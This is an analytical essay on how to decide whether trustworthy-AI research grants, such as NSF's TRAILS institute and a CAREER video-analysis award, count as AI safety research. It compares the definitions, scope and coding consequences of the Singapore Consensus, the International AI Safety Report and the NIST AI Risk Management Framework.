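# Classifying trustworthy-AI grants with the Singapore Consensus, the International AI Safety Report and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

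## Trustworthy-AI grants and the three documents

Governments, research funders and standards bodies use the term "trustworthy AI" for artificial intelligence with properties such as reliability, security, explainability, privacy and fairness. Trustworthy-AI programmes fund research on one or more of these properties. Some of this work plainly overlaps with AI safety research, but some looks more like civil-rights policy or ordinary software engineering. Anyone who adds up public spending on AI safety therefore has to decide how much of the trustworthy-AI money to count.

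That decision has to be made for each award. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds university research, is paying $499,556 through a *CAREER* award for a video analysis project whose title includes the phrase "Trustworthy, Robust, and Efficient Multimodal Framework". According to the abstract, the researchers will build a system that combines several kinds of sensory input, explains its decisions and keeps working when some inputs are noisy or missing. Explanation and reliability are standard components of trustworthy AI, but efficiency is a goal of nearly all engineering, so an analyst could defend counting the whole sum, part of it or none.

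A much larger award, $20 million from NSF, funds the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS). The University of Maryland, which leads the institute, announced the award in May 2023. Its *UMD Leads New $20M NSF Institute for Trustworthy AI* (2023) describes a plan for machine-learning specialists to work with social scientists, legal scholars and educators on what trust in AI looks like, how to build systems that merit it and which policies sustain it. The abstract, which also appears on the university's *Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS)* page, focuses on opaque systems and on communities that have had no part in developing them. Including or excluding this award changes a funding total by as much as forty awards the size of the video project.

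### What a grant record contains

NSF's public database covers awards since 1989. NSF's *Award Search Overview* lists the fields a user can search, including title, abstract, investigator, institution, programme, date and award number. NSF also attaches codes that identify the programme behind each award, and it recommends searching by code for the most accurate results. However, a code is a weak guide to what the researchers do with the money. CAREER, for instance, is an NSF-wide programme, so its code does not show whether an award concerns trustworthiness, or even AI.

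For each award, AI Analytics, a third-party site that describes the NSF data, lists both the dollars obligated to date and the total that NSF intends to pay. These amounts can differ considerably for an award funded in instalments, so a sum that mixes them means very little. Filtering by award type can also distort the total. HigherGov's *Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS)* entry classes the TRAILS award as a cooperative agreement, so a search limited to ordinary grants would omit its $20 million.

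The largest gap is the research plan, because NSF publishes only the abstract, and the proposal remains the confidential property of the institution that submitted it. The two amounts also do not show how a project divides its money among its aims. For example, the record of the video project does not show how much goes to explainability and how much to efficiency.

According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence". Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reported that "Super Intelligence" is now the federal government's preferred term in official documents and communications. The order came two days before the start of a new federal fiscal year. If award abstracts use the new term, a keyword search for "AI" will miss awards from that year onwards,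 and analysts will need to search for both terms. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), which dates from 2017, had its new title by 30 September, but its menu still listed an "AI Risk Management Framework".

### From records to totals

Grant coding turns these records into numbers. Coders read each project's title and abstract and assign the project to categories by fixed rules. The analyst then counts the projects and adds up the money in each category.

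*Trust Issues*, by the Federation of American Scientists, a US policy organisation, is a worked example of classifying grants. The Federation wanted to know what share of NSF's AI money supports trustworthy AI, a figure NSF had not published. It searched the awards of NSF's computing directorate for fiscal years 2018 to 2022, using broad keywords such as "machine learning" and "computer vision", and found about 1,000 awards a year, many of them not really about AI. It then sorted a random sample of 100 awards from each year by hand. Four categories covered trustworthy AI: interpretability, robustness and safety (combined), fairness, and privacy. Three more covered work on AI capabilities, applications of existing AI to other fields, and projects that were not about AI. Each award got a primary category and, where the abstract fit several, a second or third.

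Projects with trustworthy AI as their primary category usually received about 10% to 15% of the directorate's AI funding each year. Robustness and safety received about 6%, the largest share in most years. Including projects with only a partial focus on trustworthy AI raised the five-year figure to roughly 18%.

Those percentages amount to large differences in dollars. The Federation puts NSF's spending on AI research at nearly $800 million a year, and its programmes dedicated to trustworthiness at only about $20 million. As a rough illustration, if the computing directorate's shares held across all of NSF, the robustness and safety category alone would come to about $48 million, the four trustworthy categories to between $80 million and $120 million, and all projects with at least a partial focus to about $144 million. Estimates of NSF's spending on trustworthy AI can therefore differ sevenfold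 depending on the counting rule, even if everyone agrees on how to classify each abstract.

The percentages are also less certain than they look. With at most 100 abstracts a year, and fewer after non-AI projects are excluded, a share of 2% may represent only a few awards. The Federation describes many of its classifications as judgment calls and warns that the abstracts may omit aims that appear in the full applications. Because it put robustness and safety in one category, its results can't be used to calculate a figure for safety alone.

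The Federation took its categories mainly from a definition by NIST. It used that definition as a yardstick, meaning a document whose categories decide what counts. A yardstick with broad backing is attractive because critics of the total then have to dispute categories that many people besides the analyst support. Besides NIST's framework, the natural candidates are the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. None of the three was written to classify grants, and each has a different kind of backing.

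### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Congress had called for it in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST began with a formal request for information, held three workshops, and took public comments on a concept paper and two drafts. It also discussed the text at public forums and in many small meetings.

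The intended users are organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI, of any size and in any sector, and they adopt the framework voluntarily. Its first part lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system:

- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

A hospital about to buy a diagnostic tool could use this list to ask where the tool might fail, which is a different question from whether a research project is about safety.

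The consensus behind the NIST AI Risk Management Framework came from public consultation. Interested parties had repeated chances to object, and NIST, a government agency, decided what to keep. Taking part did not commit anyone to the view that all seven characteristics of trustworthy AI are matters of safety, or that any of them deserves research funding. NIST is revising the framework on instructions from the White House, so a grant code based on the seven characteristics should name version 1.0.

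### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report began in November 2023, when the countries at the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England, agreed to support a scientific assessment of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the report. An interim version came out in May 2024. The first full edition followed on 29 January 2025 (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *International AI safety report 2025*, 2025), and the second in February 2026.

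The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) had 96 contributing experts, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. It summarises the evidence on what general-purpose AI (AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks) can do, what risks it brings and which techniques reduce them. The report is meant to inform governments and recommends no policies. The experts also tried to record where evidence was lacking.

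*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second edition, describes a drafting procedure that separates advice from authorship. Outside specialists read early drafts. The advisory panel, reviewers from companies and civil society, and a group of senior researchers then comment on a consolidated draft, and the writing team decides what to change. The panel gives technical feedback only, and the published text does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. A country's name on the list therefore means that its government nominated someone to the panel, not that it endorsed the text.

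The first edition of the International AI Safety Report states that its experts "continue to disagree on several questions", minor and major, about capabilities, risks and remedies. Their shared summary of the evidence includes these disagreements.

The panel's membership changed between editions. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in a web notice also titled *International AI Safety Report 2026*, count 29 nominating countries. The missing country is the United States, which had a nominee from its Department of Commerce on the 2025 panel but has none on the 2026 list. The 2026 edition also narrowed the scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. An analyst who uses this edition to classify US grants is relying on a report for which the US government nominated no adviser.

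### The Singapore Consensus

*The Singapore Consensus* is the newest of the three documents and the only one about research priorities, so it is the closest to what a funder does. It came out of a meeting in Singapore on 26 April 2025, attended by more than 100 people from 11 countries. A planning committee of eight researchers wrote a consultation draft and sent it to all the participants, whose written and in-person comments led to several rounds of revision (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025). The contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, academics from Tsinghua University and MIT, and officials from government AI safety institutes. They all contributed as individuals, so the result does not bind their employers.

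The organisers of the Singapore Consensus wanted a common research agenda. The Singapore Conference on AI's page, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, describes the text as a living document and as showing "substantial consensus" on which areas of technical safety research matter. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority supplied two of the text's five writing coordinators. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, by officials of that agency, describes the core objective as a practical, shared research agenda.

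A second meeting, on 18 and 19 May 2026, again drew more than 100 participants, this time from 13 countries. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published the revised text in July. A steering committee of 14 had replaced the planning committee, but the method was the same. Everyone present commented on a draft, which was revised until it held points of broad consensus. The result is real agreement among people who often compete, but they reached it by editing, and they had all chosen to attend a meeting on AI safety. People who regard fairness or privacy as the more urgent problem had less reason to attend.

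This edition is explicitly intended to "inform research funding". It adds a guide, written partly for funders, that sorts the priorities by policy area, from cyber misuse to child safety. Nothing else in the three documents comes as close to the analyst's problem, but the guide concerns money that funders have yet to spend. A list of urgent problems can help a programme officer choose between proposals, but it is less useful for classifying a finished award that funds work on explainability, reliability and efficiency with a single sum.

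### Shared authors and shared sources

The three groups did not work separately, so their agreement on a grant is a weaker reason to count it than agreement among independent groups would be. In 2025 Song and colleagues reported that they had drawn research proposals from the International AI Safety Report, modelled their structure on it and adopted its definition of general-purpose AI. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues described the new Singapore text as an "agenda-focused complement" to the report.

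The Singapore Consensus and the International AI Safety Report also share many contributors. Four of the eight members of the 2025 Singapore planning committee had worked on the January 2025 report, Bengio as its chair and Stuart Russell, Dawn Song and Ya-Qin Zhang as senior advisers. Sören Mindermann, the report's scientific lead, and Stephen Casper, one of its writers, were among the Singapore writing coordinators. Denise Wong was Singapore's nominee to the report's advisory panel and also contributed to the Consensus. In 2026, Casper was a lead writer in Singapore and a member of the report's writing group.

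The connection to NIST is weaker. Song and colleagues list NIST as one of thirteen further sources for their research proposals, alongside AI companies, academic surveys and the UK's AI safety institute. NIST's framework is older than the other two documents and came from a separate, American consultation.

When a project qualifies under both the Singapore Consensus and the International AI Safety Report, the second result adds little to the first. A match with NIST's list adds more, though less than a match with a fully independent source would. Cases where the Singapore Consensus and the report disagree may be more informative, because their boundaries differ even though the two documents share sources and some contributors.

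## How each document relates safety to trustworthiness

Whether a grant for trustworthy AI counts as safety research depends on how safety and trustworthiness are related, and the three documents relate them differently. The 2025 Singapore Consensus includes trustworthiness in its explanation of "safe". The NIST framework lists safety as one of seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. The International AI Safety Report defines safety in terms of harm and does not define trustworthiness.

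### The definitions

*Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) begins with the debate over how to ensure that AI is "safe, i.e., trustworthy, reliable, and secure". Taken literally, this wording makes trustworthiness one of three parts of safety, so any project that makes a system more trustworthy also makes it safer by definition.

A single phrase in the introduction is weak evidence for that. The table of key terms defines fifteen expressions, including "alignment" and "control", but not "safe" or "trustworthy". Later, the Singapore Consensus refers to "safe and trustworthy systems", which would be redundant if "safe" already included "trustworthy". It also describes technical safety research as making AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful", which makes trustworthiness the aim of the whole field. Yet when it divides the field into risk assessment, development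 and control, it attaches the word only to development.

The Singapore Consensus uses "trustworthy" in its own sense. One group of its proposals would "improve trustworthiness" by limiting a system's autonomy, generality or intelligence, because a system with all three is the hardest to control. None of NIST's seven characteristics is a limit on capability. The Singapore Consensus includes trustworthiness in safety, and NIST includes fairness in trustworthiness. Because the two documents use the word differently, a coder can't conclude from these two facts that the Singapore Consensus treats fairness as a matter of safety.

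The phrase is also missing from the introduction to the 2026 edition, although Bengio and colleagues kept the sentence about making AI more trustworthy. The three adjectives still appear in the subtitle of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), but they now describe an "AI Ecosystem" and no longer explain what "safe" means. A coding rule that relies on the phrase is therefore valid only for the 2025 edition.

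NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the chapter of the framework that sets out the seven characteristics, takes a much more exact definition from ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022, a technical specification from two international standards bodies. A system is safe if, under defined conditions, it does not endanger people's lives or health, property or the environment. This approach is modelled on the engineering of physical hazards. NIST advises AI developers to take cues from transport and healthcare, and gives the highest priority to risks of serious injury or death. Its measures include simulation, testing in the intended setting, real-time monitoring and the ability to shut a system down. A hiring tool that rejects applicants because of their race fails NIST's test of fairness but would not normally count as unsafe.

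The International AI Safety Report defines safety in the glossary of each edition. In 2025 Bengio defined the safety of an AI system as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs". The examples of what to avoid were giving users dangerous information, serving nefarious purposes, and having costly malfunctions in high-stakes settings. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues defined it as "being unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions". The newer wording makes safety a matter of probability and covers harmful actions as well as harmful outputs.

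Both editions of the International AI Safety Report define safety more broadly than NIST does in one respect, because they do not restrict the kind of harm. They also treat deliberate misuse as a safety problem. NIST mentions misuse under a different characteristic, "secure and resilient", and its definition of "safe" covers only defined conditions of use. For example, a project to stop a chatbot from helping people write fraudulent emails is clearly safety work under either edition. Under NIST's list it fits better under security, though a coder could argue that it counts as safety work because fraud endangers property.

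Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report has a glossary entry for "trustworthy". The 2025 edition has a section called "Training more trustworthy models", which covers one of several ways to reduce risk, but the contents page of the 2026 edition does not use the word. A coder can therefore ignore the funder's label and consider only whether the project would make a system less likely to cause harm.

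### Three readings of the NIST list

In NIST's diagram of its seven characteristics, "valid and reliable" forms the base because NIST considers it a necessary condition of trustworthiness. Five characteristics sit on it: safe, secure and resilient, explainable and interpretable, privacy-enhanced, and fair. "Accountable and transparent" is a tall box alongside because it relates to all the others.

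An analyst who wants to use this list to count safety research can read it in three ways:

- The safe-only reading counts an award only if the work serves the characteristic "safe".
- The technical reading counts work on "valid and reliable", "safe" or "secure and resilient".
- The all-seven reading counts work on any of the characteristics.

NIST endorses none of these as a definition of safety research. It wrote the list for organisations that have to judge a particular system, so it had no reason to say which characteristics a research funder should call "safety". It expects those organisations to make trade-offs, for instance between privacy and accuracy when data are sparse, and notes that all seven characteristics rarely apply in the same setting.

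The safe-only reading follows NIST's vocabulary most closely, since it counts exactly what NIST calls safe, but it leaves out much of the work that prevents dangerous failures. For example, NIST places robustness under "valid and reliable" and says that a robust system should minimise potential harm to people when it operates in an unexpected setting. This is effectively a safety goal, but a coder applying this reading strictly would have to exclude it.

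The technical reading fixes this. The diagram seems to support it by placing safety on a base of validity and reliability, but fairness and privacy rest on the same base, and accountability touches all the other characteristics, including safety. If supporting safety were enough, the coder would have no reason to stop at three characteristics. The name "technical" is also awkward, because NIST calls all seven characteristics "socio-technical", and research on privacy-enhancing technologies is as technical as research on security. The reading also includes much ordinary engineering, because NIST treats accuracy as part of validity, and nearly every machine-learning project aims at accuracy. An analyst can reasonably choose this reading, but has to defend it without citing NIST as the authority for it.

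NIST lists "safe" as one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, so the full list does not define safety. Some support for counting all seven as safety comes from NIST's warnings that neglecting the characteristics can make negative consequences more likely and more severe, and that trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristic, but both remarks concern trustworthiness. An analyst who counts all seven is measuring spending on trustworthy AI and should label the total that way.

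The readings are nested. Every award that passes the safe-only reading passes the technical one, and every award that passes the technical reading passes the all-seven one. For any set of awards, then,

$$T_{\text{safe-only}} \le T_{\text{technical}} \le T_{\text{all-seven}},$$

where $T$ is the total amount counted. The Federation of American Scientists' sample of NSF awards gives a rough idea of the second step. Its four trustworthy categories, which cover most of NIST's list except accountability, together received roughly twice as much money as its combined category for robustness and safety, which is close to the technical reading. Moving from the technical to the all-seven reading would therefore roughly double the total. Because of that combined category, the sample can't show the size of the first step.

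### An agenda, a survey and a list of properties

Coders use the definitions, but they mostly look for an award's topic in a document and decide what to do if it isn't there. That decision depends on what kind of list the document contains.

The Singapore Consensus is a research agenda, so it lists problems that its contributors want more people to work on. To be included, a topic must be relevant to safety, fall within the agreed scope, have broad support and need further research. A problem that researchers had completely solved would drop off the agenda even though it still concerned safety. The science of child safety and image-based abuse is a partial example from the 2026 edition. In the guide for funders, Bengio and colleagues describe it as "comparatively mature" and say that the main constraint is getting companies to adopt standards and safeguards. They still list research priorities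 in that area, but a later edition might not.

Changes between editions illustrate the same point. The 2025 agenda had a separate section on metrology, the science of measurement, as applied to AI risk. The 2026 contents page has no such section, although the new chapter on evaluations still covers the gap between test results and real-world behaviour. The contributors reorganised the document, and the missing section doesn't mean that measuring AI risk stopped being safety research.

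The Singapore Consensus also states that safety is broader than its own research agenda. Both editions exclude AI policy research, but in 2025 Song and colleagues called technical solutions for general-purpose AI necessary but not sufficient for the overall safety of AI, and in 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that technical solutions alone would be "far from sufficient" without robust policies. A coder who treated every excluded topic as unrelated to safety would therefore contradict the Consensus.

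The International AI Safety Report surveys risks and ways to manage them. Each entry is a risk or technique that the writers found worth describing, given the evidence and the edition's scope. The report sometimes explains why a topic is absent. In a note on scope, Bengio and colleagues say that the 2026 edition is narrower than the 2025 edition, which also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, because they wanted it to complement other assessments of broader concerns, including one by a United Nations panel. The lack of a chapter on bias therefore doesn't mean that they found bias to be unrelated to safety. The 2025 edition listed bias as a kind of malfunction, and the 2026 definition of safety still includes harm from malfunctions.

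The 2026 International AI Safety Report can also be too broad a guide for coding grants. It divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, such as disruption of the labour market, but the definition of safety in its glossary mentions only the first two. A grant to study how AI affects employment therefore addresses a risk in the report, but may not count as safety research under the glossary. Applying the glossary strictly would exclude labour economics from the total, along with some work in the Singapore Consensus, whose research agenda includes field studies of AI's effects on labour and inequality. An analyst has to choose between the report's list of risks and its glossary definition, and should say which one the codes follow.

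NIST's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI are properties that a system can have. Some safety research is not about a property of any system, so it has no obvious place among the seven. Examples from the 2025 Singapore agenda are forecasting AI capabilities, tracking the distribution of AI chips and planning a response to AI incidents. NIST also does not present its list as complete, writing that the characteristics of trustworthy systems "include" the seven.

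### How much an absence proves

If every item on the agenda is safety research, then matching an item is a good reason to count an award as safety research. But the agenda's contributors say it is incomplete, so an award that matches no item may still be safety research.

An absence can still be some evidence. How much depends on whether the compilers would probably have included the topic if they had regarded it as safety research. Let $S$ stand for "specialists regard this topic as safety research" and $A$ for "the topic is absent from the list". Learning of the absence multiplies the odds of $S$ by

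$$\frac{P(A \mid S)}{P(A \mid \text{not } S)}.$$

If a document's stated scope excludes a topic, the topic will be absent from its list whether or not specialists count it as safety research. The probability of absence is 1 in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the absence doesn't change the odds that the topic is safety research. Suppose, for illustration, that a list contains nine in ten of the topics within its scope that specialists count as safety research, and none that they don't. The likelihood ratio for the absence of a topic within scope is then 0.1, which cuts those odds to a tenth of what they were.

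Policy research is outside the scope of the Singapore Consensus, and copyright is outside the scope of the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. Both are cases of the first kind, so a coder should record them as "outside the document's scope" rather than "not safety research". A case of the second kind requires a topic that is clearly within scope and that the contributors had every opportunity to add. Even then, the ratio won't be as low as 0.1 if the list contains only the most urgent problems, because it would leave out many genuine safety topics.

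### The Singapore disclaimer

One objection to citing the Singapore Consensus in particular as an authority on the meaning of safety is that its writers expressly declined that role. Song and colleagues found that researchers used "a variety of non-equivalent definitions", so they took what they call a "humble approach", explaining how they would use certain terms without claiming that their choices were better. The 2026 edition drops the paragraph describing this approach but keeps a note under the table of terms saying that the definitions are "not how they should be used in general".

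The objection is correct about definitions. The phrase "safe, i.e., trustworthy, reliable, and secure" has even less authority than the terms in the table, because the writers did not add it and it was gone by the next edition.

Both editions describe particular lines of work as AI safety research, and specialists at the two meetings helped choose them. These topics are evidence of what specialists count as safety research, even if they would define "safety" differently or prefer not to define it. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported high agreement on the priorities, though not on how to rank them, and acknowledged that the contributors represented only some parts of the world. Disagreement about rank matters little for coding grants, because a coder only needs to know whether a topic counts as safety research.

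The way the Singapore Consensus was drafted affects how much weight a match with one of its topics deserves. The 2025 document tried to include suggestions from academia, industry and civil society, which made it easier for a topic to be listed, but it also aimed for points of broad consensus, which made it harder. Each listed topic remained after several rounds of comment from people who were free to object. There is therefore good reason to count an award that matches a listed topic, but almost none to count one that shares only the word "trustworthy" with the Consensus.

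## Which AI systems and which kinds of work each document covers

A coder can compare an award's topic with a document's list only if the award falls within that document's scope. Scope depends on the kind of AI the project studies (the system test) and the kind of activity the grant funds (the work test). For example, all three documents cover reliability in some form, but a project to make automated braking more reliable fails the system test in two of them.

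### General-purpose and narrow systems

The International AI Safety Report has the most exact definition of the AI it covers. The 2025 edition distinguishes an AI model, the trained program that does the work, from an AI system, the product that people use. For example, GPT-4 is a model and the ChatGPT app is a system. A model is general-purpose if it can perform a wide variety of tasks, or if developers can adapt it to do so. It remains general-purpose even when someone adapts it mainly to a narrower set of tasks, and any system based on it is also general-purpose.

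The result therefore depends much more on what a system is made from than on what it does. Suppose two hospitals use software that reads chest scans. One program is a general-purpose model further trained on radiological images, an example of adaptation that Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) give in the second edition. It passes the system test. The other is a neural network trained from scratch on only chest scans. It fails, even if the two programs are equally accurate and make the same mistakes. A coder can't decide from an abstract that mentions only "deep learning for chest scans".

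A model can also be general-purpose within a single field. Both editions of the report count AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules, as general-purpose. Bengio and colleagues explain in 2026 that such models are useful for several other tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact. The Singapore Consensus takes its definition of general-purpose AI from the report, but both of its editions use AlphaFold as an example of high intelligence in a narrow domain. This is not quite a contradiction, because they cite the 2021 version of AlphaFold. A coder classifying an award for a biology model should apply the report's definition and ignore the Consensus's example.

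The 2025 International AI Safety Report leaves narrow AI systems out of its scope because general-purpose AI has advanced faster, its risks are less well understood, and other forums already deal with subjects such as autonomous weapons. The report still uses evidence about narrow systems throughout, and names biased hiring decisions, car crashes and harmful treatment recommendations among the harms they can cause. A project on automated braking is outside the report's scope, but it may still be safety research.

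The Singapore Consensus is less consistent across editions. In 2025, Song and colleagues wrote that they focused "primarily" on general-purpose AI, which leaves room for exceptions. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues kept that word but added that narrow systems such as self-driving cars are out of scope. A coder using the 2025 edition could therefore justify including a driving project that closely matched a listed topic, but the 2026 edition excludes the same project.

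The NIST framework has no such limit. It covers "AI systems" of every kind. NIST advises that AI safety practice learn from transport and healthcare, fields with many narrow systems, and align with each sector's existing standards. The braking project and both programs that read chest scans easily pass NIST's system test.

### Hard cases for the system test

Much academic work on robustness and interpretability uses small image classifiers, because they take little compute to train and are easy to inspect. A classifier that sorts pictures into fixed categories is a narrow system. Where a document's scope excludes narrow systems, a project that uses such a classifier fails the scope test if the coder judges it by the system in the laboratory, but may pass if the coder judges it by the systems the method is meant for.

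Judging a project by the systems it is intended for, rather than the ones it is tested on, fits the Singapore Consensus better. Song and colleagues recommend research on "model organisms", simplified AI systems that researchers give a particular flaw to check whether a safety method detects it. They compare these systems to laboratory mice. Such work is valuable for what it reveals about more advanced AI, so it would make little sense to reject a project because its test system was simple. Both editions also include formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues concede that current verification methods are not practical for frontier systems but list the research anyway, so a method can evidently qualify before it works on general-purpose AI.

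Researchers can claim wide application in nearly any machine-learning abstract, so a coder should look for evidence. A plan to test the method on a general-purpose model is enough. Without one, the method should address a problem that the document describes in general-purpose AI, and it should not depend on the original task. A technique for tracing a network's behaviour back to particular training examples would pass, since both Singapore editions list that problem and the technique could apply to many kinds of network. A defence that works only because road signs have standard shapes and colours would fail.

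The 2025 International AI Safety Report focuses on AI at least as capable as the most advanced systems of its time, such as GPT-4o, and the 2026 report focuses on risks at the frontier. University teams seldom train comparable models, so coders who treated this focus as a requirement would reject a large share of academic grants. However, the definition of general-purpose AI sets no minimum capability, so a small language model that can translate, summarise and answer questions meets it. Excluding research on such a model while admitting research on image classifiers would be odd.

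A robot run by a general-purpose model counts as general-purpose AI. Both editions of the International AI Safety Report list robotics systems as a type of general-purpose AI, and both editions of the Singapore Consensus include models whose outputs are robotic actions. By contrast, a warehouse arm whose software can only pick up one kind of box is too narrow to count. Many robots combine a general-purpose model that plans the task with a conventional controller that moves the joints. The whole robot counts as a general-purpose system, but a coder could reasonably exclude a project that concerns only the controller, because the controller is a narrow component.

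The same reasoning creates a conflict over self-driving cars. If a manufacturer builds its driving software on a general-purpose model, the car is a general-purpose system under the report's definition, but the 2026 Singapore Consensus lists self-driving cars as narrow. Bengio and colleagues present the exclusion of self-driving cars as a consequence of the definition, so a car that meets the definition should be coded as general-purpose.

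Both Singapore editions also use self-driving cars to illustrate how AI systems can fail when they interact. A car that has learned to drive safely among human drivers may be unsafe among other self-driving cars, which behave differently. The 2026 edition keeps this example even though it places such cars out of scope. The example illustrates a kind of failure that the contributors expect among AI agents in general, so it is not a reason to admit research on driving. A project that used simulated traffic to develop a general theory of these failures could pass in the same way as the work on image classifiers, but a project to coordinate cars at road junctions would not.

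**Awards made before general-purpose models.** The Federation of American Scientists' sample of NSF awards ends two months before the launch of ChatGPT, and most of the researchers had little or no access to a general-purpose model. Under a strict system test, the safety total would be close to zero in 2018 and rise steeply after 2022. Much of that increase would come from the definition, because it would occur even if the same teams worked on the same problems throughout.

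The Singapore Consensus treats older work as part of the field. Both editions quote Weld and Etzioni's 1994 argument that society will reject autonomous agents unless there are credible means of making them safe. They also cite a 2018 proposal to have AI systems debate each other so that a weaker judge can oversee them. It therefore makes sense to classify older awards by the rule for small models, which is whether the method or problem carries over to general-purpose AI. An analyst who wants to know only how much money goes to research on general-purpose AI can keep the strict test, but the result isn't suitable for showing how safety funding has grown.

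### Trustworthy and powerful

Of the three documents, the Singapore Consensus sets the strictest limits on the kinds of work it covers. Both editions include technical safety research that aims to make AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful", but exclude policy research.

The word "merely" excludes research whose only result is a more capable system, but it allows research that makes a system both safer and more capable, such as reducing the number of false statements a chatbot makes. Some listed work consists of building new capabilities. Bengio and colleagues (2026), for example, call for AI tools that help defenders find and patch software vulnerabilities faster, because attackers are already using AI to find them. A coder therefore can't reject a project just because it would make AI more powerful.

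The coder can require a stated aim other than better performance. In the NSF video project, explanation and tolerance of missing inputs would qualify, but efficiency alone would not. Neither edition specifies how large a part of the project that aim must be, although in 2026 Bengio and colleagues caution against "safetywashing", the use of safety to justify research that does nothing for it. An abstract is poor evidence on this point because applicants choose its wording and know what the programme wants to fund.

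### The areas of the two Singapore editions

Song and colleagues divided technical safety research into three areas in 2025:

- Risk assessment covers methods for estimating how likely and how severe a harm is, such as tests for dangerous capabilities.
- Development covers work on a system before its release. Researchers specify how it should behave, build it to meet the specification and verify that it does.
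- Control covers monitoring and intervention after release.

The boundary between development and control depends on what counts as the system. For example, building a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons belongs to development if the filter is part of the system, but to control if the system is only the language model behind it. The choice of definition doesn't affect a funding total, but it can make a breakdown by area unreliable.

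In 2026 Bengio and colleagues added societal resilience as a fourth area, because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. In 2025 it had been only a short section, at the end of the chapter on control, about how infrastructure and institutions could withstand disruption by AI. The new chapter also covers monitoring of the wider AI ecosystem, previously a separate section under control, and adds a section on infrastructure and institutions for AI agents.

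As a result, some awards change area between editions. Watermarking, which marks AI-generated content so that people can identify it, counts as control research in the 2025 edition and as resilience research in the 2026 edition. If an analyst coded older awards with the 2025 edition and newer ones with the 2026 edition, spending on control would appear to fall and spending on resilience to rise. Comparing areas over time requires coding all the awards with the same edition.

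### The line between technical and policy research

Neither edition defines policy research. Their agenda for technical research includes a good deal of social science. Under risk assessment, both editions list field tests, which study AI in actual use, and forecasts of AI's effects on society. The field tests cover topics such as labour, inequality, political polarisation, mental health and education. Bengio and colleagues (2026) cite an analysis that a sociologist could have led. It examined posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT and found that discussion of emotional dependence rose sharply nearly six months before the mainstream press reported on the problem.

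Organisational safety is even further from computer science. When a company discovers that its system behaves dangerously, the outcome depends partly on whether staff can raise the problem with senior management and whether managers have a reason to act. Both editions include research on these processes and incentives, and both note that aviation and nuclear power have long done such work. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues add that existing methods could probably have prevented some recent incidents, and they want researchers to study what inside companies keeps those methods from being used.

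Incident response also involves both engineering and policy. In 2025 Song and colleagues called for research on how to report incidents quickly and how to isolate a compromised component while critical functions keep running. Isolating a component is mostly an engineering problem, but fast reporting depends partly on rules about who must tell whom. The 2026 goals include government preparation for biological and cyber attacks, and a shared system through which companies and countries report incidents. Such a system would be hard to design without doing something very like policy research.

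The 2026 chapter on resilience covers the design of markets, reputation systems and contracts for AI agents. One of its research priorities is "studying which levers governments and companies can use to mitigate risks". Studying the levers available to governments is ordinarily considered policy research, so this priority contradicts the exclusion of policy research if both are read literally.

The exclusion makes most sense if it depends on what the research produces. On this reading, it rules out projects whose main product is an assessment of laws, regulations or public spending, or a proposal for new ones, such as a comparison of liability rules for chatbot companies. Projects qualify if they measure AI's behaviour or effects, or develop a tool or procedure for controlling AI or coping with its failures. One example is a study of whether chatbots make lonely people lonelier. Hardware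 that lets one country check what another is running on its chips would also qualify. Both editions list such mechanisms, partly because they could help verify international agreements.

This reading is an interpretation, and it leaves unclear whether a study of government levers would qualify, so coders need a way to record such awards as uncertain. Some awards would qualify only in part, such as TRAILS, which combines technical and policy work.

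A broader reading of the exclusion, ruling out everything outside computer science and engineering, would be easier to apply. Coders would agree more often, and the total would be smaller. But it would reject field studies and organisational research that the Consensus expressly includes, so the analyst could no longer cite the Consensus to support the result.

### Risk-management practice and research

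The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations, but it does not exclude policy research. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues describe laws in the European Union, South Korea and California. The evidence gaps they list include how to encourage or enforce the use of safeguards and how far companies keep their voluntary commitments. A grant to study enforcement would therefore address a question in the report but fall outside the scope of the Singapore Consensus.

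The chapter on risk management also became broader between editions. In 2025 its title was "Technical approaches to risk management", and its sections included training methods, monitoring and technical methods for privacy. The 2026 chapter, titled "Risk management", has no privacy section but adds sections on organisational practices and societal resilience. The second edition covers fewer risks than the first but gives more space to non-technical ways of managing them.

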